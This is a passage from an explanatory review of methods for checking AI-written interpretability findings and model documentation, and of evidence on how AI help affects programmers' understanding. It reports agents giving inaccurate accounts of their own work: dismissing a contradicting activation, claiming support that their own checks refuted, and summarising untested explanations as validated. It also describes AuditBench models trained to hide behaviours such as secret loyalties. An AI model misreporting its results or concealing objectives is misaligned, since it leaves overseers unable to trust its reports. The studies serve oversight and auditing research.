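Khan and colleagues ran HyVE again without the testing stage, so that the first hypothesis became the explanation. The share of correct task descriptions fell by 14 percentage points for Gemini, 10 for Claude, 3 for GPT-5.4 and 1 for Qwen. The two smaller drops could be due to chance, since results varied by a few points between runs. But the larger drops for Gemini and Claude are good evidence that experiments can improve an agent's explanations.

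An agent without a fixed procedure may skip the experiments. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, which ran on the same Claude model as HyVE but could choose its own method. It described the tasks correctly as often as HyVE did, but it altered the target model to test cause and effect in only 15 cases. In 12 others it only observed the model, and in four it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model. An agent's correct description of what a model does is therefore weak evidence that the agent studied how the model does it.

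#### A circuit in a larger model

The benchmark's models are small and unusually orderly, so Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on ten components of Llama 3 8B that earlier work had linked to adding three numbers. They deliberately included some components whose output resembles the answer but which have little effect on it. Three people rated the descriptions:

| Model running HyVE | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
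|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini wrote the best descriptions on the benchmark but was by far the worst here, because it often treated a resemblance to the answer as proof of a causal role. Ten components are too few for a firm ranking, but the reversal suggests that good results on small models may not carry over to large ones.

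### Agents that search for features

Someone auditing a model may not know which of its features to examine. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that finds features for a topic and then refines their descriptions. One feature's original description was about technology and troubleshooting. After testing the feature on new texts, the agent added that it also responds to informal French.

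The study's main figures are weaker evidence of improvement. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ranked each one-shot description against up to four refined versions, using seven measures such as detection and fuzzing. A refined version came first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But if all five descriptions were equally good, one of the four refined versions would come first 80% of the time by chance. With GPT-4o mini, the one-shot description came first for 37% of features, nearly twice the 20% expected by chance. The agent had used the same seven measures to guide its revisions, which should have helped the refined versions.

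*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a related task. Ten agents each received 20 concepts, such as cats or Portuguese text, and had to find the best feature for each among 131,072 features of Gemma 2 9B. The researchers compared the agents' choices with features selected by experts. The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 for choosing features that respond to the concept and not to similar material, close to the experts' 98.9. For choosing features that bring the concept into the model's writing when strengthened, the best score was 31.5, compared with 57.7 for the experts.

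While looking for a feature for cats, Claude Opus 5 found one with an activation of 32.9 on sentences about cats. It then tested "Copycat killer", which produced an activation of 44.0, and "Catalytic converter", which produced 24.5. The feature was responding to the letters "cat", so Claude rejected it and chose the experts' feature instead. An explainer that saw only sentences about cats would probably have accepted the first feature.

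In one search for a Portuguese feature, Claude Opus 5 again designed a good test, using the same sentence in Portuguese, Spanish and English. The feature it chose activated less strongly on the Portuguese version (3.8) than on the English one (4.5). Claude had this evidence but submitted the feature anyway. Strengthening the feature did not make Gemma write any Portuguese.

### Reports that contradict their own experiments

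An agent's report can make an unfavourable result look harmless. The model GLM-5.2 had to find a feature for descriptions of clinical symptoms. It tested its candidate on a patient's medical history that mentioned no symptoms, and the feature activated strongly, at 70.3. Tan and colleagues found that the model's report dismissed this activation as negligible.

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, examined 30 interpretability projects, 20 by an AI agent and ten by people, and found similar problems. In one project, the agent set out to find the IOI circuit and reported strong support for the hypothesis, although its own check had shown that the circuit retained −4.2% of the full model's performance. A good circuit should retain most of it. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent was repeating what it remembered of published work. In another project,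 the agent claimed that a circuit was important, although removing it had less effect than removing random components (0.73 times as much).

Of the 30 projects, 23% failed a check on whether their main choices and conclusions were adequately justified. This figure includes the projects by people, and a project failed if an AI evaluator objected in at least one of three runs, so it is not an error rate for agents' conclusions.

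The final report can also omit failed tests. If HyVE runs out of attempts without confirming any hypothesis, it keeps the latest one as a tentative explanation. But the standard instructions for its final summary describe all components as validated, so readers may not learn which explanations never passed a test. Khan and colleagues themselves recommend keeping failed and incomplete experiments visible for people to review.

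Despite these cases, testing can improve on a first guess, as it did when Claude rejected the false cat feature and when HyVE was used with Claude and Gemini. But it helps only if the experiment ran and could have contradicted the explanation, and the agent read the result correctly. A report's mention of experiments doesn't establish any of this.

Reading a report is also a poor way to decide which projects to distrust. When Bai and colleagues' AI evaluator could run a project's code, it agreed with human experts on more than 80% of the checks. Agreement fell to about 45% on average when the evaluator could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it. In those conditions it also failed too many projects, rejecting sound work as well as missing errors.

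## How can AI-written documentation be checked?

Other kinds of AI-written text also need more than a careful reading. The weakest checks rely on output from the AI that wrote the text, stronger checks compare the text with documents, and the strongest checks test the system that the text describes.

### Asking the explainer how sure it is

A model's stated confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. For example, answers given with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested the calibration of four oracles with the Taboo game, which has 20 secret words. Each oracle made 6,000 attempts to name a model's secret word and rated its confidence in each attempt from 0 to 100.

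The expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, and N is the total number of answers. The oracle for Gemma 2 9B wrote "100" almost every time but was right only 21.7% of the time, so its ECE was 1 − 0.217, or 0.783. The oracle for Qwen3.6-27B was, on average, more confident when it was wrong than when it was right.

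The oracles had some information about their own reliability that these numbers did not reflect. Torrielli and colleagues also compared the probabilities each oracle gave to five fixed labels, from "very low" to "very high". This measure ranked a right answer above a wrong one 64% to 81% of the time, compared with 40% to 53% for the written numbers and 50% for guessing.

The oracles did better still when they had to choose from a list of the 20 words. Accuracy rose from 22–43% to 53–65%, and right answers ranked above wrong ones more than 90% of the time. But an auditor looking for an unknown hidden objective wouldn't have such a list.

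### Running the explainer several times

For free-text answers, agreement between repeated answers is a better guide to correctness than a stated confidence score. Torrielli and colleagues asked each question 20 times and used the most common answer's share of the total as its confidence score. Right answers then ranked above wrong ones 72% to 89% of the time. Repetition across neighbouring tokens is a similar clue to whether NLA texts are correct.

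An explainer can also decline to answer when its samples disagree. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that an oracle was right 46.6% of the time on a secret-word task when it always answered. When it answered only if at least eight of ten samples agreed, it answered 19.4% of the questions and got 94.3% of those right. Out of 100 questions, its wrong answers fell from about 53 to one, but its right answers also fell from 47 to 18. This suits someone who will act on each answer, but not an auditor who wants leads to investigate. Telling a model to write "not found" is less dependable, because the model has to detect that it lacks evidence, which NVIDIA's generator often failed to do.

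Checking whether a model answers consistently doesn't catch mistakes it makes every time. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions with known answers, along with variants that reworded the question, translated it or reordered the options. Consistent answers were wrong 5.8% of the time and inconsistent ones 34%, so accepting only consistent answers would have lowered the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. But most answers were consistent, including 60% of the wrong ones. In 78% of these consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant.

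Reasoning before answering makes wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, and measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question coincide:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong answers, and nₐ is the number of those that gave answer a. If three of five wrong answers are the same and the other two differ from them and from each other, C = (3 × 2) / (5 × 4), or 0.3. Reasoning raised C in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on one set of maths problems. The models also made fewer mistakes with reasoning, so majority voting stayed about as useful overall, but repetition was less likely to expose the remaining mistakes.

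### Tracing single claims to a source

Documents provide evidence that does not come from the explainer. The best-known method for using them is FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. A language model splits the text into atomic claims, each of which states one fact.
2. A search finds passages relevant to each claim in a reference source, such as Wikipedia.
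3. A language model decides whether the passages support the claim.
4. The score is the share of claims with support.

A summary of the invented training pipeline described earlier includes the sentence "Training makes three passes over 1,024,000 de-duplicated messages". The files support two of its three claims, the number of passes and the number of messages, but the configuration file switches duplicate removal off. A single verdict on the whole sentence would hide either the error or the two correct facts. *Wyvern* (2026), which describes a system for writing reports with citations, checks claims instead of sentences for this reason.

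Language models are good at splitting a text into separate claims. Two researchers checked 410 claims from 15 texts for *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026). Only one claim misstated the original text, and 13 others made no sense without their context.

The score still depends on how finely the model splits the text. A text with one true statement and one false one scores 50%, but if the model divides the true statement into four claims, the score rises to 80%. *DecMetrics* (2025) cites evidence that fact-checking results depend on how the text is split. It also describes successors to FActScore, including VeriScore, which checks whether each claim is verifiable, and Molecular Facts, which adds enough context for each claim to make sense alone. HallDetect, the system in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*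 (2026), changes the third step by using a specialised model to decide whether one text follows from another. It compares the strongest support for a claim with the strongest contradiction.

Tracing claims to their sources would catch MCTidy's invented audiences and most of MCGenie's mismatched numbers. It would miss an error that is also in the source, such as the outdated number of frequency channels in the Whisper paper. It also can't settle claims about a model's internals, because no document contains the answer.

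### Judges and juries

An LLM judge usually decides whether a passage supports a claim, and error rates vary widely between judges. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared judges with a human annotator on 492 sentences from 100 summaries. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark, and Llama 3.1 8B disagreed on up to 29%.

Stronger judges can do much better. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), an annotator found 46 unsupported claims in a sample of 101. Gemini 3 Flash missed none and GPT-5.2 missed one, with few false alarms. However, the researchers had chosen the sample so that Gemini had accepted about half of the claims and rejected the rest. Any unsupported claim that Gemini misses is one it has accepted, and the sample contained only about 50 accepted claims. That is a smaller share than in normal use if Gemini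 usually accepts most claims.

Judges can also differ over what counts as support. *EJAI* (2026), which describes an AI system for debating the environmental effects of data centres, reports different judges' verdicts on the same 185 claims. GPT-4o found 3.8% unsupported, GPT-6 Astra 13.5%, and the human raters 9.5% on average.

GPT-4o agreed with the human raters 90.0% of the time, slightly more often than the raters agreed with each other (88.6%). However, a judge that approved every claim would have matched about 90.5% of the human labels. When errors are rare, counting how many known errors a judge catches is more informative than measuring its agreement with humans.

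#### Why more judges add little

If judges made independent mistakes, a majority vote among several would be much more reliable than one verdict. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one statement follows from another, which is close to checking source support. If k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, the panel is worth this many independent judges:

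n = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, n is 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. Adding more similar judges could raise n to at most 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and when they were unanimous they were right 90.9% of the time. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on one dataset and better on two others. A judge counted as wrong if it disagreed with most of 100 human annotators, and Kohli chose many items that had divided the annotators. Judges would probably make fewer errors on clear-cut claims, such as which licence applies, but they could still make the same errors as each other.

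Using more varied judges doesn't necessarily help. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing model families did not by itself make errors independent. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the judges included Jev, the fixed-answer model from Chen's tests. On 82 of 83 items where Jev was confidently wrong, the median verdict of three LLM judges was the same wrong answer. Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the reference answers. Still, a unanimous jury, such as the one that graded MCGenie's cards, can't replace having a person check a sample.

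### Systems with a known answer

Nobody can look up the correct description of a neuron, so researchers sometimes test explainers on systems they built themselves. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) contains over 2,000 functions that imitate parts of a network. One returns a country's capital, but returns "undefined" for countries in South America. The agent being tested chooses inputs, sees the outputs and describes the rule.

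The best agent in 2023 failed to adequately describe 48% of the functions it was tested on. The descriptions tended to capture the general rule but miss local details. Current agents are much stronger, so this figure is mainly of historical interest. The test can miss omitted exceptions. For some functions, a language model reads the description and uses it to pick the matching input-output pair from three options. If a function treats South America differently, a description that leaves this out passes unless the tested example happens to come from there.

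Whole models can serve the same purpose if researchers plant a behaviour in them. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret geopolitical loyalties, and not to admit it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts. The success rate rose to 58.0% when the agent had a tool that wrote many varied openings for the model to continue.

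The result depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the same tool, the agent succeeded in 83% to 87% of attempts on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but the tool helped much less with models that had learned it from examples. Some tools also produced accurate evidence that the agent failed to use or could not separate from noise.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere, 2026) found similar variation among 61 small models trained with seven techniques. More realistic training often made the planted behaviour harder to find, so success with planted behaviours may overstate how well an explainer would do with natural ones. A known-answer test also measures an explainer's general performance, so it cannot establish that a particular description of a real model is right.

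### Predicting what the system will do

A prediction test can be applied to a particular explanation of a real model. A reader forecasts what the model will do on a new input, once with the explanation and once without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure the benefit as a share of the possible improvement:

gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

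If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, the gain is 0.05 / 0.20, or 0.25.

Mayne and colleagues applied the test to 18 models that explained their own decisions, for example about whether a patient has heart disease. Five other models then predicted what the original model would decide if one or two details changed. The explanations improved these predictions, with gains of 11% to 37%. Explanations from a different model helped less, even when that model was stronger. This is a disadvantage for AI systems that describe other systems.

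An explanation can also mislead readers. In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. For instance, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women. Its explanation was that it would not take active measures. But when the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

#### CHIVE

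It is essential to compare predictions made with an explanation to predictions made without one, because a good reader may predict just as well from other evidence. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) shows this with CHIVE, an AI pipeline that finds unexpected behaviour and edits the prompt to discover its cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B wrote that the code randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers, but in only one of 30 after CHIVE renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", so the names had caused the mistake. Investigations like this cost about $1 to $2 each.

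Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into 1,294 claims that a particular edit would substantially change what Gemma did. Claude Opus 4.8 read each conversation and estimated the chance that the claim was true. It could also consult one of three tools covered earlier. The table gives the chance that it rated a true claim above a false one, with the results for two other models:

| What the reader could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
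|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 81.4% | 81.9% | 79.3% |
| Also an activation oracle | 81.0% | 81.0% | 78.4% |
| Also an NLA | 80.8% | 81.2% | 65.4% |
| Also SAE feature descriptions | 81.2% | 80.9% | 74.6% |

No tool improved any model's predictions. The tools changed some of Claude's answers, but they introduced about as many mistakes as they corrected. In one conversation, Gemma looked up a streaming channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's texts were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Claude wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

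An LLM judge examined the NLA texts for 479 of the true claims and found an explicit statement of the cause for only three. Many other texts contained hints, but these mostly repeated what the conversation already showed.

The tools' descriptions did not help with this task, but they may still have been true. Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviours caused by something in the prompt, and anyone with access to the model could find those causes by editing the prompt. The same kinds of tools have helped auditors find behaviours planted in models, where the concept that reveals the behaviour often appears nowhere in the conversation.

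### Changing the system

Readers may predict well from an explanation that names something which merely accompanies the real cause. An intervention can separate the two by changing the supposed cause and nothing else. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, proposes a procedure with five stages:

1. State in advance what would count as evidence.
2. Find candidate features.
3. Remove or alter them and measure the effect on the model.
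4. Repeat the test with different wording and content.
5. Measure how well the features would work as monitors in practice.

Munigety tried this on GPT-2 small and the IOI task, in which the model has to name the recipient. For each of 16 names, an SAE had a feature that was much more active when that name was the right answer than when it was the wrong one. The test measured how strongly GPT-2 preferred the right name:

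Δ = score of the right name − score of the other name

Δ was about 3.7 on average. Removing one feature lowered it by about 0.7 when the feature's name was the right answer and had almost no effect otherwise. This supports the claim that the features contribute to the answer. But GPT-2 still answered correctly on 98% of prompts when 15 of them were removed together, so removing the "Mary" feature would usually not stop it from answering "Mary".

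Rewording the prompts left the features strongly active, but removing them then had less than half as much effect as before (0.42 compared with 0.89). A description of when a feature is active can therefore stay accurate while a claim about its influence becomes much less accurate. The features that distinguished most sharply between the two roles also tended to have the weakest effects, with a correlation of −0.56. With only ten features this could be chance, but it gives no reason to assume that the most selective features have the largest effects.

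Of the methods here, interventions provide the strongest evidence, but their results still need interpretation. If intervening on a feature doesn't change the model's behaviour, the explanation may be wrong, or the model may have another way to reach the same answer, as GPT-2 evidently did. If the behaviour changes, the feature contributes to it, but the words describing the feature could still be wrong, as Šekrst and Geld argue about NLA texts. Munigety's study covers only one task in one small, old model.

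### How many claims to check

Nobody can check every description in a file of thousands, but a random sample can put a limit on the error rate. The chance that n randomly chosen claims are all correct is again (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is now the share of all claims that are wrong. The highest error rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, makes this chance equal to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a reviewer checks 60 claims and all are correct, the true error rate is probably below about 5% (the 95% upper confidence limit is 4.9%). A single error among the 60 would raise that limit to about 7.7%. To lower it to 1%, the reviewer would need to check 299 claims and find no errors. When no errors are found, the limit is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of claims checked.

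The sample needed to check a large collection doesn't grow with the collection, so about 300 claims are enough for either ten thousand descriptions or ten million. For a single card, it makes more sense to check every fact, since the original cards in the MCTidy study had a median of only 69.

The checker has to draw the claims at random from the whole collection. Finding 60 correct claims in one card reveals little about the others, because errors can cluster in certain cards, as MCTidy's did. The calculation also holds only if the checker notices every error. If the checker catches only half of them, the limit on the error rate doubles, to about 10% for 60 apparently correct claims. This is a reason to measure how many errors an LLM judge misses before using it on a large sample.

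### Finding what is missing

Checking a sample of a document's claims can't reveal omissions, because the sample includes only what the document says. A model card made up of ten true sentences about the model's size would pass this check even if it left out a known danger.

A fixed checklist can find such gaps. Before reading the card, the reviewer lists the questions every card should answer, such as who should not use the model and which groups the tests covered. The reviewer marks each question as answered, "not found" or missing. *MetaGAI* used a fixed set of fields in this way to expose the gaps in GPT-5-Mini's well-rated cards. A checklist for feature descriptions could include questions about weaker activations, effects on the model's output, and results on a second collection of texts. Any checklist will still miss what its author did not think to include.

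### A card and feature list with their checks

The table below applies these methods to an invented example in which the shop with the refund feature trained its customer-service model using the pipeline with 16 processors. The times are rough estimates for an expert who already has access to the model and files, and exclude computing time.

| Entry | Suitable check | What could still be wrong | Expert time |
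|---|---|---|---|
| **Card:** "Training used 1,024,000 messages" | Trace it to the training log | The log may count messages that the program skipped | 5 minutes |
| "The pipeline removes duplicates" | Trace it to the settings of the actual run | The filtering code may have a bug | 15 minutes |
| "Each update uses 512 messages" | Recalculate it from the configuration file and launch script | A processor may have failed during the run | 15 minutes |
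| "The model answers 94% of test questions correctly" | Run the test again | The questions may not resemble real ones | 90 minutes |
| "For use by the shop's support staff" | Ask the developers | Other people may use it anyway | 10 minutes |
| "Limitations: not found" | Use a checklist, then ask the developers and read complaints | Some limitations may not have come to light | 25 minutes |
| **Feature list:** "Active when a customer asks for a refund" | Write refund requests without order numbers, and other messages with them | It may have further triggers | 30 minutes |
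| "Makes the model apologise" | Suppress and strengthen the feature, then do the same with random features | Other features may have the same effect | 2 hours |
| **Activation in words:** "The model thinks this customer is lying" | Predict replies to edited messages with and without this text | "Thinks" may be the wrong word even if the predictions improve | 3 hours |

The six card entries take two hours and 40 minutes to check, and the other three take five and a half hours. A language model could do the tracing for the card, and the expert could check a sample of its verdicts. The refund description is the best explanation to test first, because half an hour is enough to show that the feature responds to order numbers instead.

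## Does relying on AI-written explanations hide gaps in human understanding?

Most of these checks need an expert who knows the system well enough to choose a test and interpret the result. One worry about AI-written explanations is that they will leave fewer people with that knowledge, without anyone noticing. The argument has three steps:

1. A fluent explanation makes readers feel that they understand a system.
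2. Readers who feel this way stop examining the system itself.
3. In time, nobody has the independent knowledge to notice that an explanation is wrong.

Most of the evidence comes from programmers who had AI write code for them, and from older research on how people judge their own understanding. It shows fairly clearly that people often learn less when AI does the work. The evidence is mixed on whether they notice that they have learned less, and only a few anecdotes suggest that nobody is left to catch errors.

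### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002, the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil reported that people overrate how well they can explain everyday objects. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, answered a question about the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the items. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

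People may confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a Bluetooth speaker. That person wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. Similarly, a reader who learns from a model card what to type into a model may feel they know how it produces its answers.

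Rozenblit and Keil's participants gave their first ratings before reading any explanation, so the experiment doesn't show that explanations make overconfidence worse. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* argues that people are especially prone to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, cite experiments in which people who searched the internet for explanations mistook access to information for their own knowledge. In other experiments they cite, people said they understood a phenomenon better after learning that scientists understood it, and students who answered test questions with AI help overestimated what they knew.

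Comparing self-ratings with test scores can make people with very low scores look more overconfident than they are, because such scores often reflect bad luck as well as little knowledge. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* notes that this explains part of a related finding, the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which most non-experts overestimate their skills. How much it explains is debated.

### What programmers learn with AI help

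In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) describe a controlled experiment they ran for Anthropic. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for running several tasks at once. The participants had up to 35 minutes to write two programs with it. Half of them had access to an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

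The AI group scored 17% lower. Osmani (2026), in *Comprehension Debt*, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without. (The paper also reports a difference of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is closer to 15 percentage points.) Shen and Tamkin express the size of the effect as Cohen's d:

d = difference between the group averages / standard deviation of the scores

The gap was about three quarters of the typical spread between individuals (d = 0.738). Everyone in the AI group finished both programs, while four of the 26 people without AI did not, but the AI group was not significantly faster.

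The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them what to look for. People need the same skill to check AI-written work.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, 2026) found that university students with ChatGPT scored 89% on coding tasks, compared with 69% for those without it, but only 41% on an immediate recall test, compared with 53%. The ChatGPT group also recalled less two days later. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they forgot in between, so the ChatGPT group seems to have taken in less at the start.

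In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe, then tested how well they understood their own code. Some students had an agent that edited their files directly. The rest had a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students answered the 12 test questions with their files closed and could see only the short extracts of code included in the questions.

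The agent's users built more accurate websites in less time, but scored much lower on the questions (d > 0.8). They could review every edit and read the agent's summaries of its work. Providing an explanation was therefore not enough to make people understand the code.

The one exception was questions that showed an extract of code and asked how the website would behave if that extract changed. The agent's users did no worse on these. They could evidently still reason about code in front of them, but they knew less about what was in their own files and what it was for.

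Balepur and colleagues also had the students add features without the agent. Students who had used the agent earlier did slightly better because they started with better code. Among students whose first versions were equally accurate, those who had used the agent did worse.

#### How large the loss is

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) gives a sense of how large the loss of understanding is. Each of the 35 participants wrote one short Java program alone and another with a chatbot, and only read the task description for a third. The researchers then planted errors in both programs and in an existing solution to the third task, and asked the participants to find them.

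| Code | Planted errors found | Average time on the search |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with the chatbot | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

Participants who used the chatbot spent about ten minutes less on programming but half a minute more on searching for errors, and they missed more of them. That trade-off may be worthwhile for programs this small. Participants who relied heavily on the generated code and copied the task description into their prompts took longer to find each error.

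Oertel and colleagues also describe two smaller experiments with less clear results. In one, with 15 people, GitHub Copilot improved performance without improving comprehension of the existing code. The other, with 21 people, found no major difference in comprehension between participants who used AI and those who did not. Studies of this size could easily miss a moderate effect.

All these experiments lasted hours or days. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) warns that they don't prove that AI is eroding learning on a large scale. Controlled studies can measure what people learn, but they include few people, and the records of AI use that cover millions don't show what anyone has learned.

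### When AI help adds to understanding

The results depended heavily on how people used the AI. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the participants with AI into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code and pasted in the result | 4 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find errors or check the code | 4 | 24% |
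| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then questioned it to understand the result | 2 | 86% |

The last three groups scored about as well as people without AI, or better. The two people in the group with the highest average worked almost the same way as those who pasted in code, but then asked follow-up questions. However, the groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so those who asked questions may have been more curious or capable to begin with.

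Asking for an explanation did not help everyone. In Balepur and colleagues' study, six of the agent's users asked it to explain the code, with requests such as "First, explain the whole project". They averaged 64% on the comprehension questions, about the same as users who pasted in the task requirements (65%). These results may differ from Shen and Tamkin's because a general request produces a summary to skim, whereas people who ask a specific question have already noticed what they don't understand. The sample is too small to confirm this.

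More comments in the code didn't seem to help either. Balepur and colleagues found that users understood their code less well when a larger share of it was comments. Some participants said that comments made it easy to see where to add a feature, but one of them said the code as a whole was much harder to understand because they hadn't reviewed it. The comments may not have caused the difference, since longer and more complicated programs may also have more of them.

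Other studies found better understanding in particular circumstances:

- In the Copilot experiment with 15 people, those who checked the code more often understood it much better.
- Chou and colleagues, whose work Oertel and colleagues summarise, gave 16 people a diagram of an AI-built project. It helped shift their understanding towards how the parts fit together.
- In the human test of SAEExplainer described earlier, people who read better feature descriptions were better at choosing the text that activated each feature.

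*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Among most users, practice patterns that suggested AI use were associated with slower improvement. But among recent users who had reached the ICPC, a leading university contest that bans AI, those who shifted further towards these patterns performed better when working without AI. The study suggests that the contest selects for people who use AI to supplement their practice rather than replace it. The study is observational, so it can't show that AI caused either result.

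In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with optional AI help, then alone again. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and people asked more often when help cost them less. The study links this decline to help that replaced people's own reasoning. An explanation that appears automatically beside every feature or file is free to the reader, so it may be especially likely to have this effect.

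### Do people notice what they don't understand?

Programmers in two studies were more aware of their gaps than the illusion of explanatory depth would suggest. In Balepur and colleagues' study, people who used the agent rated their understanding lower than people who used the chatbot did. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people without AI reported learning more than people with it. These comparisons show only that the group that understood less rated itself lower, so both groups in each study could still have overrated themselves.

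Oertel and colleagues had each person rate their self-written program and their AI-assisted one on a five-point scale before the search for errors. Each extra point was associated with about 20% less time to find each error. But 18 of 33 people gave both programs the same rating, while 12 rated their self-written program higher and three rated the AI-assisted one higher. Many people therefore did not notice a difference that appeared in the average results.

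Readers of documentation may be less aware of gaps in their understanding than programmers who use AI-generated code. The programmers know they didn't write the code they paste in, and may remember what writing code themselves feels like, while readers of a model card usually have no similar experience to compare with.

### Why people stop looking

*The Vibe Paradox* (2026) compared how 11 people worked with a chatbot and with a coding agent over 22 sessions. When they used the chatbot, they asked questions about the code and checked each change by reading it. When they used the agent, they told it what the app should do and then tried out the result. They also trusted the AI more when they used the agent.

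Checking the app is a real test, but it covers only what the person thinks to try. Osmani gives the example of an item that turns completely transparent when a user drags it. Nobody would think to write a test for this, but a person who had read the code might notice the cause.

The evidence that people check less overall is weaker. Ten participants in Oertel and colleagues' study said they had checked the AI's code only superficially, and one described the process as "tests pass, zap, done". But the screen recordings showed no obvious difference between the two conditions in how many people ran the program, used the tests or reread the task. People may have done the same checks with less thought.

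People also stop looking for reasons other than feeling that they understand. In Balepur and colleagues' study, several students felt no need to review the code because they could see the website working. Another rarely reviewed it despite knowing this would be "detrimental in the long run". Most of the agent's users realised that they understood less but still preferred it because it was quick and easy. For such people, a warning about overconfidence would change little, and requiring them to look at the system would probably do more.

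### Engineers who cannot follow their code

The best-known case from 2026 concerns OpenAI. *AI Now Writing Code That Humans Can't Even Understand* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an interview with Jordan Nanos of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who said OpenAI engineers had shown him the code of a kernel, a program that controls how a graphics chip carries out a calculation. According to Nanos, the engineers knew a great deal about the hardware and the concepts but had "no idea" what this kernel did, even going line by line.

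This is a visitor's impression of the engineers, not their own account. Nanos said that AI tests the kernels, that they are correct and fast, and that people may not need to reason deeply about the code, so he was not reporting a failure. The case shows that experts can lose track of a program's details, but the program worked, and its speed and output were easy to measure. A description of a model's hidden objective is much harder to test.

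In *Stack Underflow*, Malouf (2026), a software engineer, says that engineers have become managers of Claude Code and asks how he can manage work he is forgetting how to do himself.

Osmani retells a case from Margaret-Anne Storey, who studies software engineering, in which a student team could no longer make simple changes without breaking something by the seventh week of a project. Nobody on the team could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together, though the code was not especially messy. Student teams can get into this state without AI, so one example can't show how much AI contributed.

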